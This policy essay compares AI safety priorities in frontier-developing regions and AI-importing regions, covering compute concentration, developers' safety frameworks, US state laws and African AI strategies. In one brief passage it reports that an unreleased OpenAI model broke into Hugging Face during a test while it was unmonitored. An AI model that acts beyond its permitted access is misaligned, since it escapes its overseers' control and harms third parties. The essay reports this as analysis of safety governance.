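# Why AI safety priorities differ between frontier-developing and importing regions

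## Developers, importers and two meanings of AI safety

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing harm, and people in different places have different harms in mind. Before a company in San Francisco releases a new model, its staff test whether the model could help an attacker make a biological weapon. A health ministry that pays to use the same model may worry more that it will mistranslate a prescription. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides", according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts set up by the United Nations General Assembly. The company and the ministry would both call their concern AI safety, but a good result on the weapons test does not show whether the model can translate a prescription correctly.

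The divide between them runs, roughly, along the line between places that build the most capable AI and places that buy it in.

### Who develops and who imports

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so a model that qualified two years ago probably no longer does. A frontier-developing region is one whose companies train such models, chiefly the United States and China. An importing region mostly uses models, chips and cloud services from elsewhere. Many importers belong to the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Asia and Oceania, but a rich country can also import nearly all its AI.

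Countries can be placed on a spectrum from developing frontier models to importing them, with the United States and China at the developing end. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates are in the middle. They import the strongest models but have capital, engineers and some models of their own. The UN panel lists the Emirati Falcon family and projects in India, Japan and South Korea among the world's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's service. Most of Africa and Latin America are at the other end, with little domestic computing power and few companies that train large models.

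The European Union does not fit neatly into either group. It has one well-known developer, Mistral in France, but it imports most of the frontier models it uses and holds under 5% of the world's frontier computing power, according to estimates in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026). However, no large developer wants to lose a market of roughly 450 million people, so the EU can attach conditions to sales. For instance, companies that place high-risk AI systems on the EU market will have to report serious incidents to the authorities. A small importer can pass the same requirement, but it has much less reason to expect a foreign company to change its product in response.

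### How concentrated development is

The usual measure is compute, the computing power (mainly specialised chips) that developers need to train and run models. According to the panel figures in UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026), the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and the rest of the world shares the remaining 10% or so.

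Those figures describe 2025. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a newer estimate based on customs records. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American lead also seems to be growing, since the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a report on the same data by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

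One estimate counts large machines by location and the other follows shipments of chips, so the difference between 15% and 10% does not mean that China's share has fallen. The Federal Reserve (2026) also treats its own figures for China as lower bounds, because they cover only systems that researchers could verify. A better count might move China's share by several points, but it would change little for the governments of countries such as Zambia or Bolivia.

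China has a much larger share of notable AI models than of chips. By the panel's figures, Chinese institutions produced 35 notable models in 2025, about a third of the total, compared with 59 from American institutions and 13 from the rest of the world. Private companies made 91% of the notable models. Firms therefore make most decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and governments, including the American one, do not start with direct control over them.

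### Five layers of dependence

An importer depends on a chain of suppliers, each with a different hold over its customers. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. Five broad layers cover most of what matters to an importing government: chips, cloud services, access to models, applications, and evidence about safety.

The rest of the AI industry depends on chips, which very few companies make. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The most advanced chip factories need lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company. Taiwan and the Netherlands therefore hold strong positions in the AI supply chain, even though they train few if any frontier models.

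A chip supplier controls how many chips a buyer gets, how good they are and when they arrive, and the supplier's government can overrule all three through export controls. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only around 10% of the computing power, as 何 reported, because it relies heavily on weaker chips and must work within export rules. The supplier's control is strongest at the moment of sale, since a chip generally keeps working once the buyer has it. Some chips also arrive despite the rules. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought compute equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

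A country without its own chips can rent time on someone else's through the cloud, and most countries have to. Only 32 countries have specialised AI data centers, and more than 150 have virtually no access to the computing power needed to train a modern model, according to a study by the Oxford researchers Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu, described in The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

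A cloud provider sets the price, decides who waits when capacity runs short, and can close an account. Renting compute is therefore a weaker position than owning it, because the provider can still cut off access after the contract begins. In the NZ Herald, Lehdonvirta compared compute producers to oil producers because both control access to a critical resource.

Building a data center at home helps less than it may seem to, because a machine's location does not determine who uses it. Many of the machines in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) serve remote customers through the cloud. Liu and Turobov show that ownership and location can also differ elsewhere in the AI supply chain. Vietnamese firms hold one recorded position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Swiss-based companies hold nine, while Switzerland's territory hosts one. Having a headquarters or a factory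 within its borders does not by itself give a government control.

The difference between developers and importers is a matter of degree even among the leading AI countries, since China is also exposed to foreign restrictions. In November 2026, new American rules restricted access to overseas data centers that Chinese developers had relied on. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that these rules, together with tighter measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), delayed releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5.

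Most organisations that use AI reach a finished model through an API, which sends their requests to the developer's machines and returns the answers. They don't handle chips or rent raw computing power themselves. The developer decides who may connect, which version they get and what the model will refuse to do. The developer or its government can also withdraw the model.

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, Americans included, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had imposed the restrictions as export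 controls, by letter.

The disruption was limited. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers who lost the best tool could still use the next best. Lutnick also reopened Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter that a commenter quoted in the forum thread *If this becomes the norm*. Still, a foreign hospital or bank that had built a service on either model got no notice and had no one in its own country to appeal to. The American order was also part of a wider trend. In July, *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) described both Washington and Beijing as tightening their control over frontier models.

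Users can avoid this layer with open-weight models, because no one can recall a file they have already downloaded. But the developer also cannot see how people use the model or step in when someone misuses it.

**Applications.** An application is the product that a nurse, farmer or loan officer sees, such as a translation tool or a credit-scoring service. Its supplier chooses which languages it supports, what data it keeps and what happens when a user reports a mistake. Importing countries have more control over applications than over anything further up the chain, because a local firm or ministry can build the product itself. The panel reports, for example, that health workers in Rwanda responded well to an application that gives clinical support with translation to and from Kinyarwanda. But if a local product runs on a foreign model, changes the developer makes to that model carry over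 to the product.

**Evidence about safety.** This layer is easy to miss because it is not a physical good. A safety evaluation is a test meant to show whether a model could cause a given kind of harm. Developers largely design the evaluations of their own models, and government experts mostly receive the results that developers choose to share. Developers therefore control which dangers are tested, in which languages, and how much importers learn.

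Some governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. Orembo (2026) points out in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that their access often depends on voluntary arrangements with the companies. Countries that cannot run their own tests rely on evidence from elsewhere. The panel found that many advanced economies also lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A ministry can sometimes switch cloud providers or download an open model, but it has a harder time making up for evidence that no one has gathered.

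### Model risk, deployment risk and structural risk

Liz Orembo, who works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, calls the two meanings of safety model risk and deployment risk. Model risk comes from what a model can do, such as aiding a cyberattack or acting against instructions, while deployment risk comes from who uses it, where and how.

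Developers' safety policies deal mainly with model risk, and a recent case shows why it worries them. In tests in 2026, a new model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets. The danger comes from the model's ability to find such flaws, which is available in any country where someone can use the model.

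One of Orembo's examples of deployment risk is a credit-scoring system that quietly shuts informal workers out of finance. The system needs no dangerous capability to do this. It may work tolerably well where most people have payslips and bank records, and badly where most people work for cash. Orembo therefore argues that a model can pass every frontier safety evaluation and still cause harm abroad, because the institutions around it are different. The examples show that testing the model alone would miss such harms, but Orembo gives no counts, so the article cannot show how common they are.

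Some risks fit neither description. Structural risk is slow, society-wide risk such as concentrated power, dependence on foreign suppliers or weakened democratic control. The panel uses taxation as an example. If AI moves income from wages to the profits of a few companies, a country that relies on taxing wages loses revenue, and if those companies are abroad, it may have trouble taxing the profits. This can happen without any model malfunctioning or any ministry misusing one.

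The categories overlap, and the OpenBSD flaw falls into all of them. The ability to find it is a property of the model. The harm it causes is a question of deployment, because it depends on whether a hospital's technicians, for example, install the repair. The chance to repair it first is a structural matter, because developers gave their strongest bug-finding models only to selected, well-connected organisations. Language problems also cross the categories. Models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so a safeguard against weapons advice can fail for much the same reason as a medical translation.

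Model risk and deployment risk therefore concern both developers and importers. The panel judged the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has fewer resources to absorb an attack and recover from it. A model that can break into a power grid may be more dangerous to a country that trains no frontier models than to the country that built it. Orembo also calls the worries about frontier models legitimate, but objects that the tests cover only those.

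## What frontier developers' safety frameworks cover

Frontier safety frameworks are policies in which developers publish which severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a danger level. Anthropic's first version dates from September 2023. At a summit in Seoul the next year, developers made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks focused on severe risks (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, so a company's choice of which risks to list can shape the law.

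### From a named harm to a release decision

A safety framework starts by defining which harms are severe enough to justify holding back a product. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The developer then works out how a model could cause such a harm. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026) describes two routes to a chemical or biological catastrophe. In the first, a model helps someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. In the second, a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent PhDs wants to develop a new weapon. Such a team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, but a model could do the specialist's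 job instead.

Each route has a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards, and the company tests its models against these thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that in September 2026 the company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached the first threshold but not the second. Some of this uncertainty comes from the framework itself. Anthropic writes in the RSP that it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

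OpenAI has a comparable threshold for cybersecurity, which it calls Critical. A model reaches it if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, all without human guidance. Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach that level in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards. For the first of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, these include classifiers (smaller programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the protections, and security against theft of the model. Safeguards can require substantial computing power. OpenAI's new system for monitoring its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing those models need, as Constantin (2026)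 reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

That system came after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI was not running the monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Frameworks that tie safeguards to capability share this weakness, since the safeguards come too late if the developer underestimates the capability.

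The last step is deciding whether to release the model, in what form and to whom. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold in two forms: Fable, with strong safeguards, for everyone, and Mythos, for organisations that pass a check.

Anthropic also no longer has to stop when a model crosses a threshold. GovAI notes that the original RSP committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model when it has clear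 evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Whether a dangerous model reaches the market therefore depends partly on Anthropic's beliefs about its rivals, and outsiders would find those beliefs hard to check.

### Three frameworks compared

The table below covers the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, but it still applied the existing one to Astra in September. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page between October 7 and November 9 do not include a replacement.

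| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3, September 2025 |
| Risk categories | Chemical and biological weapons (existing and novel); misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. Five further areas under study, including nuclear threats and self-replication | Misuse (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation); automated machine-learning research; misalignment |
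| Severity threshold | No number | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No number; severity follows from capability levels |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
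| Outside review | Compulsory for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models; otherwise mostly optional | At the company's discretion; on-site pilot since November 2026 | At the company's discretion |

The three companies' frameworks overlap a good deal. All of them cover biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. They differ on cyberattacks, which have no separate threshold in Anthropic's RSP, and on manipulation, which only Google DeepMind lists.

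In all three companies, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough to sell work for the company that sells it. Anthropic has the most elaborate check on this. The members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. The trust and the board must both approve a risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk. The trust can also demand an outside review by people with no financial interest in Anthropic. These reviewers can publish their criticisms as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

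The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says that this internal check remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. In November OpenAI began a pilot in which staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models and safeguards on site (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). All four organizations specialize in testing or interpreting AI models, so the pilot adds independence but not necessarily knowledge of the places where customers will use the models.

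### How severe is severe?

Until early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used almost the same numbers to define catastrophic harm. Ireri and colleagues quote Anthropic's earlier definition of a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it. The RSP no longer gives such a figure. Anthropic now uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. The closest equivalent to a numerical threshold is in a footnote on novel weapons, which refers to consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

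Now that Anthropic has dropped its figure, it is harder to say in advance whether a particular disaster would count. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* had already criticised vague wording in 2025, before that change. Every developer it assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because words such as "severe" and "acceptable" had no measurable conditions attached. But a precise number can also mislead, because a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars is recoverable for the United States but exceeds the yearly output of most African countries.

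The two American state laws set much lower thresholds. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53, so the final thresholds may match.

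The law's monetary threshold is therefore at least a hundred times lower than OpenAI's, but SB 53 covers few additional kinds of harm. It counts only harm from a single incident in which the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The harm from a credit-scoring system that shut a million informal workers out of finance over five years would not qualify, however large the total loss.

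Anthropic deals with such legal definitions in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. So the company has a formal process for cyber risk, even though the RSP has no cyber threshold.

### Chinese developers

The three frameworks in the table all belong to American companies or their subsidiaries, so this could be a developers' agenda or a Western one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, one of the organisations in OpenAI's pilot, lists nine developers whose policies contain capability thresholds. Eight are American and the other is G42, from the United Arab Emirates.

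Chinese companies are absent from that list, but they do not necessarily ignore severe risks. Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments from the AI Industry Alliance of China. Their promises included setting up safety teams and testing their models by attacking them.

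The closest Chinese counterpart to the American documents is probably the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed AI developer, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross. The risks it covers include cyberattacks, biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, and nearly all of them also appear in Google DeepMind's framework.

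Developers in both countries thus share a concern about severe model risk, but the evidence that they share a practice is weaker. A promise to test models is less specific than a published threshold with safeguards, and a laboratory's framework does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. An importer that builds on one of their models may therefore find it harder to learn which severe risks the developer tested for and what result would have stopped the release.

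### What developers publish elsewhere

The frameworks leave out most of what a health ministry or an election commission would ask about, though developers do some work on these subjects elsewhere. In its RSP, Anthropic says that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and refers readers to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

Anthropic's Usage Policy covers many deployment risks. The version that took effect in November 2026 added a section on deceptive campaigns after the company found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using its models to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It also revised the rules on elections and clarified the requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026).

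Anthropic also tests for some of these problems. The system card for Mythos 5.1 reports mixed results compared with the previous model on requests that touch on the Usage Policy, users' wellbeing and bias. A mixed result on these tests has different consequences from a bad result on a weapons test. The Usage Policy mainly sets rules for customers. The RSP sets rules for Anthropic, with thresholds and a formal approval process, but it has no threshold for bias or poor advice that would oblige the company to add safeguards.

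In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk under its Preparedness Framework, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. It continued to publish reports about influence operations, including one in October 2026. In May 2026, it brought harmful manipulation back in a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) wrote to show how its practices fit new legal requirements, including SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU code names harmful manipulation as one of the risks that developers must assess. Evidently, a regulator with a large enough market can get a developer to restore a risk it had dropped.

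Child safety also has its own publications. In October 2026 OpenAI released a community safety report together with new protections for teenagers. The company has also published test sets for health and languages that others can use. *HealthBench* (2025) consists of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria from 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, and an earlier release translates a widely used general-knowledge exam into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. These are useful, but the translated exam measures what a model knows, not whether its safeguards still work in Yoruba.

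A few developers use broader frameworks. METR notes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's policies emphasise domain-specific risks instead of focusing only on catastrophic ones. Developers with narrower frameworks therefore chose that scope, and they have given reasons for it.

### The case for a narrow scope and the objection to it

Under its published criteria, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if the harm it could lead to is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible, The Decoder reported. A new pathogen would meet all five criteria. It would also cross borders, so a country that had never bought the model could suffer as much as one that had. By contrast, a hospital that discovers its translation tool confuses antibiotics with insecticides can stop the harm from spreading by switching the tool off, though that may be too late for a patient who has already followed the advice.

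Developers can also prevent these harms in ways nobody else can. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. A government in Nairobi or La Paz cannot add those safeguards before release, but it can, in principle, test a credit-scoring product on local borrowers before allowing banks to use it. On this view, developers deal with the dangers inside the model, and people closer to the user deal with the rest.

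This is a reasonable division of labour, and importing countries benefit from the developer's half. But deployment problems do not always have local solutions. A ministry can stop using a model that translates badly into Tigrinya, but the developer chose the training data and is in a much better position to fix the translation. Requiring that a harm be measurable also favours risks that already have tests, so a problem without a test is less likely to get the attention that would lead someone to build one.

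When a framework covers a risk, the developer has a reason to pay for tests, monitoring and outside experts, even when monitoring alone takes a fifth more computing. The RSP, for instance, commits Anthropic to ambitious research projects on security, but it has no similar commitment to test how models behave in clinics with unreliable electricity or in languages with little training data. Ireri and colleagues point out that evaluations inform both developers' release decisions and governments' policy decisions, yet most evaluations come from Western settings.

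Public money could follow the same priorities. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law under which developers would test for four catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency with the power to act on the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the risks as biological weapons, large-scale cyber operations, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research. An agency with that mandate would presumably hire biologists and security experts before speakers of languages such as Tigrinya.

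The RSP does not give spending by type of risk, so it is hard to say how much testing this displaces. A company that cut its biosecurity tests might also spend the savings on new products rather than translation. The effect on what developers look for is better documented. In the 2025 assessment of frameworks, most developers scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because they concentrated on categories they had chosen in advance.

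Another remedy would keep the existing categories. Ireri and colleagues focus on severe harm but want developers to test for it under African conditions, where the same model may be connected to a weaker power grid or a health system with fewer backups. Developers would then spend more on risks that the frameworks already name, in places where they seldom test.

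## What African governments ask for

African governments mostly ask for electricity, data centers, trained people and software in their own languages, so that AI can raise incomes. Most of these requests have little to do with testing frontier models. The fullest joint statement of these aims is the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which its Executive Council adopted in Accra that July. The African Union leaves its 55 member states to carry out the strategy, so it is closer to a shared list of aims than to a law. Reducing risk is one of the strategy's five focus areas, alongside benefits, capabilities, cooperation and investment.

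### Risks in the continental strategy

The African Union sorts the main risks into four groups. Environmental risks are carbon emissions, the use of fresh water to cool data centers, and electronic waste. "System-level" risks are bias and loss of privacy. "Structural" risks include job losses, wider gaps between men and women, unequal access to AI, and threats to intellectual property. The last group, risks to African values, covers disinformation, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance, the misuse of indigenous knowledge, and foreign-made AI that weakens national sovereignty.

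The list includes neither biological weapons nor a model that escapes its developer's control. The AU comes closer to the developers' concerns in a later chapter on safety and security, where it warns that generative AI could help with cyberattacks and fraud, erode trust in government, and create physical dangers as it enters critical infrastructure and military systems. In a footnote, the AU cites a British government paper on frontier AI as its source for these threats. It also describes how a military system that wrongly predicts a conflict could help start one, as each side arms itself against the other's preparations.

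The same chapter defines safe and secure AI quite narrowly, as a system that unauthorised people cannot get into, that leaks no data, and whose operators quickly find and contain any breach. A model that gave a paying customer good instructions for making a pathogen could meet this definition.

The AU mentions existential risk in a recommendation that its Commission lead Africa's part in global debates on the subject, but it does not explain there what the risk would be. Its most ambitious proposal on advanced AI is a regional ethics board that would review applications from research groups that want to build new large-scale systems with significant effects on African societies. A developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou would have no obvious reason to apply, and the proposal includes no penalty for those that don't.

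### Two years on

The AU set aside 2025 and 2026 for governance frameworks, national strategies and fundraising. A review follows in 2027 and the core projects start in 2028, so under this timetable the AU would not be expected to have achieved much by now.

Some of the preparatory work has been done. The 2024 strategy called for experts to study AI's effects on peace and security, and the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI* describes a group with that task, which reports every six months and serves a renewable four-year term. In April 2026 the AU's Peace and Security Council held a ministerial meeting on AI. It supported the principle of meaningful human control and asked for coordinated African positions in global negotiations, according to Amani Africa's *From Optimism to AI Realism*. An Algerian minister at the meeting called for an integrated continental framework for governing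 AI, according to APS's *Algeria calls for continent-wide AI governance framework* (2026). Algeria, at least, does not seem to think the strategy already provides one.

The AU Commission has also signed an agreement with Google on AI and cloud infrastructure, which the African Union (2026) describes as a way to build Africa's "sovereign digital capacity". The deal may provide computing power that member states could not otherwise afford. However, Google is one of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, so the agreement could deepen the dependence that the strategy warns about.

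By April 2026, about 17 of Africa's 54 countries had adopted a national AI strategy, according to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which draws on a workshop with officials from 12 African countries. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) found that around 34 countries had published no AI policy or roadmap by October 2025. Gabon was finalising a strategy in November 2026, according to Whitehead's *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (2026), and the East African Community had put a draft regional strategy before ministers, according to Whitehead's *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*.

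Carrying out a strategy is harder than adopting one. Officials at the workshop described pilot projects losing funding, skilled people leaving, and foreign aid falling. The OECD adds that most countries already have relevant regulators, such as data protection authorities, but that these have limited ability to assess AI-specific risks.

### Development in every strategy, safety in some

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) contains the most systematic comparison of African positions. Iluobe and Selvan collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued by ten governments and the AU between 2023 and 2026. They also read the national strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries, plus the AU's. The collection was too small and varied to classify with software, so they read each document in full and rated it by judgment.

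They rated strategies on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and depth, meaning how specific a document is about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. For speeches, they replaced depth with overall posture. A "development champion" talks mainly about growth, a "governance advocate" puts more weight on ethics and regulation, and a "strategic balancer" combines the two.

They also separate proximate safety from structural safety. Proximate safety covers near-term harms from existing systems, such as disinformation and biased decisions. Structural safety covers risks such as concentrated power. It also includes advanced AI that pursues goals harmful to people, which developers would treat as a model risk.

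The table combines their ratings of strategies and speeches. A dash means that they did not rate that type of document.

| | Strategy: tone | Strategy: safety | Speeches: tone | Speeches: safety | Speeches: posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Cautious | High | Cautious | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Enthusiastic / instrumental | Medium | Strategic balancer |
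| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Instrumental | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Instrumental | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Instrumental | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Enthusiastic | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Enthusiastic | Low | Development champion |
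| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Mixed | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Enthusiastic / instrumental | Low | Development champion |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Enthusiastic | Low | Development champion |
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | – | – | – |
| Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | – | – | – |
| Benin | Instrumental | Low | – | – | – |
| Mauritania | Instrumental | Low | – | – | – |
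| Uganda | – | – | Enthusiastic | Low | Development champion |

The table leaves out two ratings that hardly vary. Emphasis on development is high in every strategy and in every government's speeches except Morocco's, where it is medium. Depth is "substantive" for every strategy except Mauritania's, which is "moderate".

Nigeria connects AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Attention to safety ranges from high in two countries to low in six. Governments that discuss safety mostly mean disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs.

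These priorities make sense for the uses governments have in mind. Agriculture employs roughly 45–60% of Africa's workforce, according to the OECD, and an AI tool for farmers depends less on a frontier model than on soil data, a low price and an adviser the farmer trusts. A ministry that buys such a tool mainly needs to know whether it identifies pests correctly.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

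The finding on development is solid, since it holds for every strategy. But governments usually write national AI strategies to promote AI, and Iluobe and Selvan compare African documents only with one another. They acknowledge that Africa is not unique in putting adoption before governance. The ratings therefore can't show that African governments care less about safety than, say, European ones.

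The safety ratings are weaker evidence. They are based on thirty-five documents for eleven governments and bodies, or about three each, and language barriers kept some material out. The study does not report whether a second reader would have given the same scores. It also gives twelve national strategies in one place and thirteen in another, and its table lists thirteen. The depth rating is of little use for comparison because Zambia and Kenya receive the same one.

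Ethiopia's safety rating depends on which documents are assessed. Its strategy rates medium-high, the same as Kenya's and above South Africa's, but its speeches rate low. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed's remark "Our slumber worries me more than AI" fits the low rating. Yet in April 2026 Ethiopia's foreign minister chaired the AU's ministerial meeting on AI, and *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* (2026), from the country's news agency, ENA, described Ethiopia as warning of rising digital threats. A prime minister promoting investment and a foreign minister at a security meeting are likely to stress different things, and with only a few speeches per country, a single speech can change a country's rating.

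Iluobe and Selvan rate Morocco highest among African countries for emphasising the risks of advanced AI, but this rating also calls for some caution. Morocco is not on the OECD's list of countries that have adopted a national strategy, so the rating presumably rests on a policy framework with less official weight.

The study overstates its case when it concludes that African strategies give structural risks no attention. Kenya's strategy covers the power of technology platforms, and the AU's warns that foreign AI may undermine sovereignty and democracy. Both are worries about concentrated power and dependence, which the study itself counts as structural. It would be more accurate to say that African governments have written a good deal about who controls AI but little about the risk of AI escaping human control.

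### Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

Kenya and Nigeria both adopted AI strategies in 2025 that pay more attention to safety than most, but they approach it differently. Kenya's strategy lists data colonialism, labour displacement and platform power as problems for government to address. Data colonialism is the idea that foreign companies collect a country's data and keep most of the value, much as colonial powers did with raw materials. The harms Kenya lists can occur even if a model works exactly as its developer intended.

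Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing risks and sorting them into explicit categories, which makes it closer in form to the developers' safety frameworks. It can take in new risks, including those of frontier models, but officials who can carry out the assessments are in short supply. Kenya, by contrast, has named a specific problem, platform power, but the companies that hold this power are mostly abroad.

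Nigeria is also trying to reduce its dependence by building its own model, Atlas, which covers the country's three major languages and Nigerian-accented English. The government focuses on good data and specialised models for areas such as farming, health and law. It has not tried to match frontier models, which would often be prohibitively expensive.

South Africa's AI policy is less settled than Kenya's or Nigeria's. It published a National AI Policy Framework for comment in 2024 and was still developing the strategy itself in April 2026, according to the OECD. The framework's provisional section on safety and security calls for strong cybersecurity and ways to identify and reduce risks, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). This makes the framework more cautious in tone than Kenya's or Nigeria's document.

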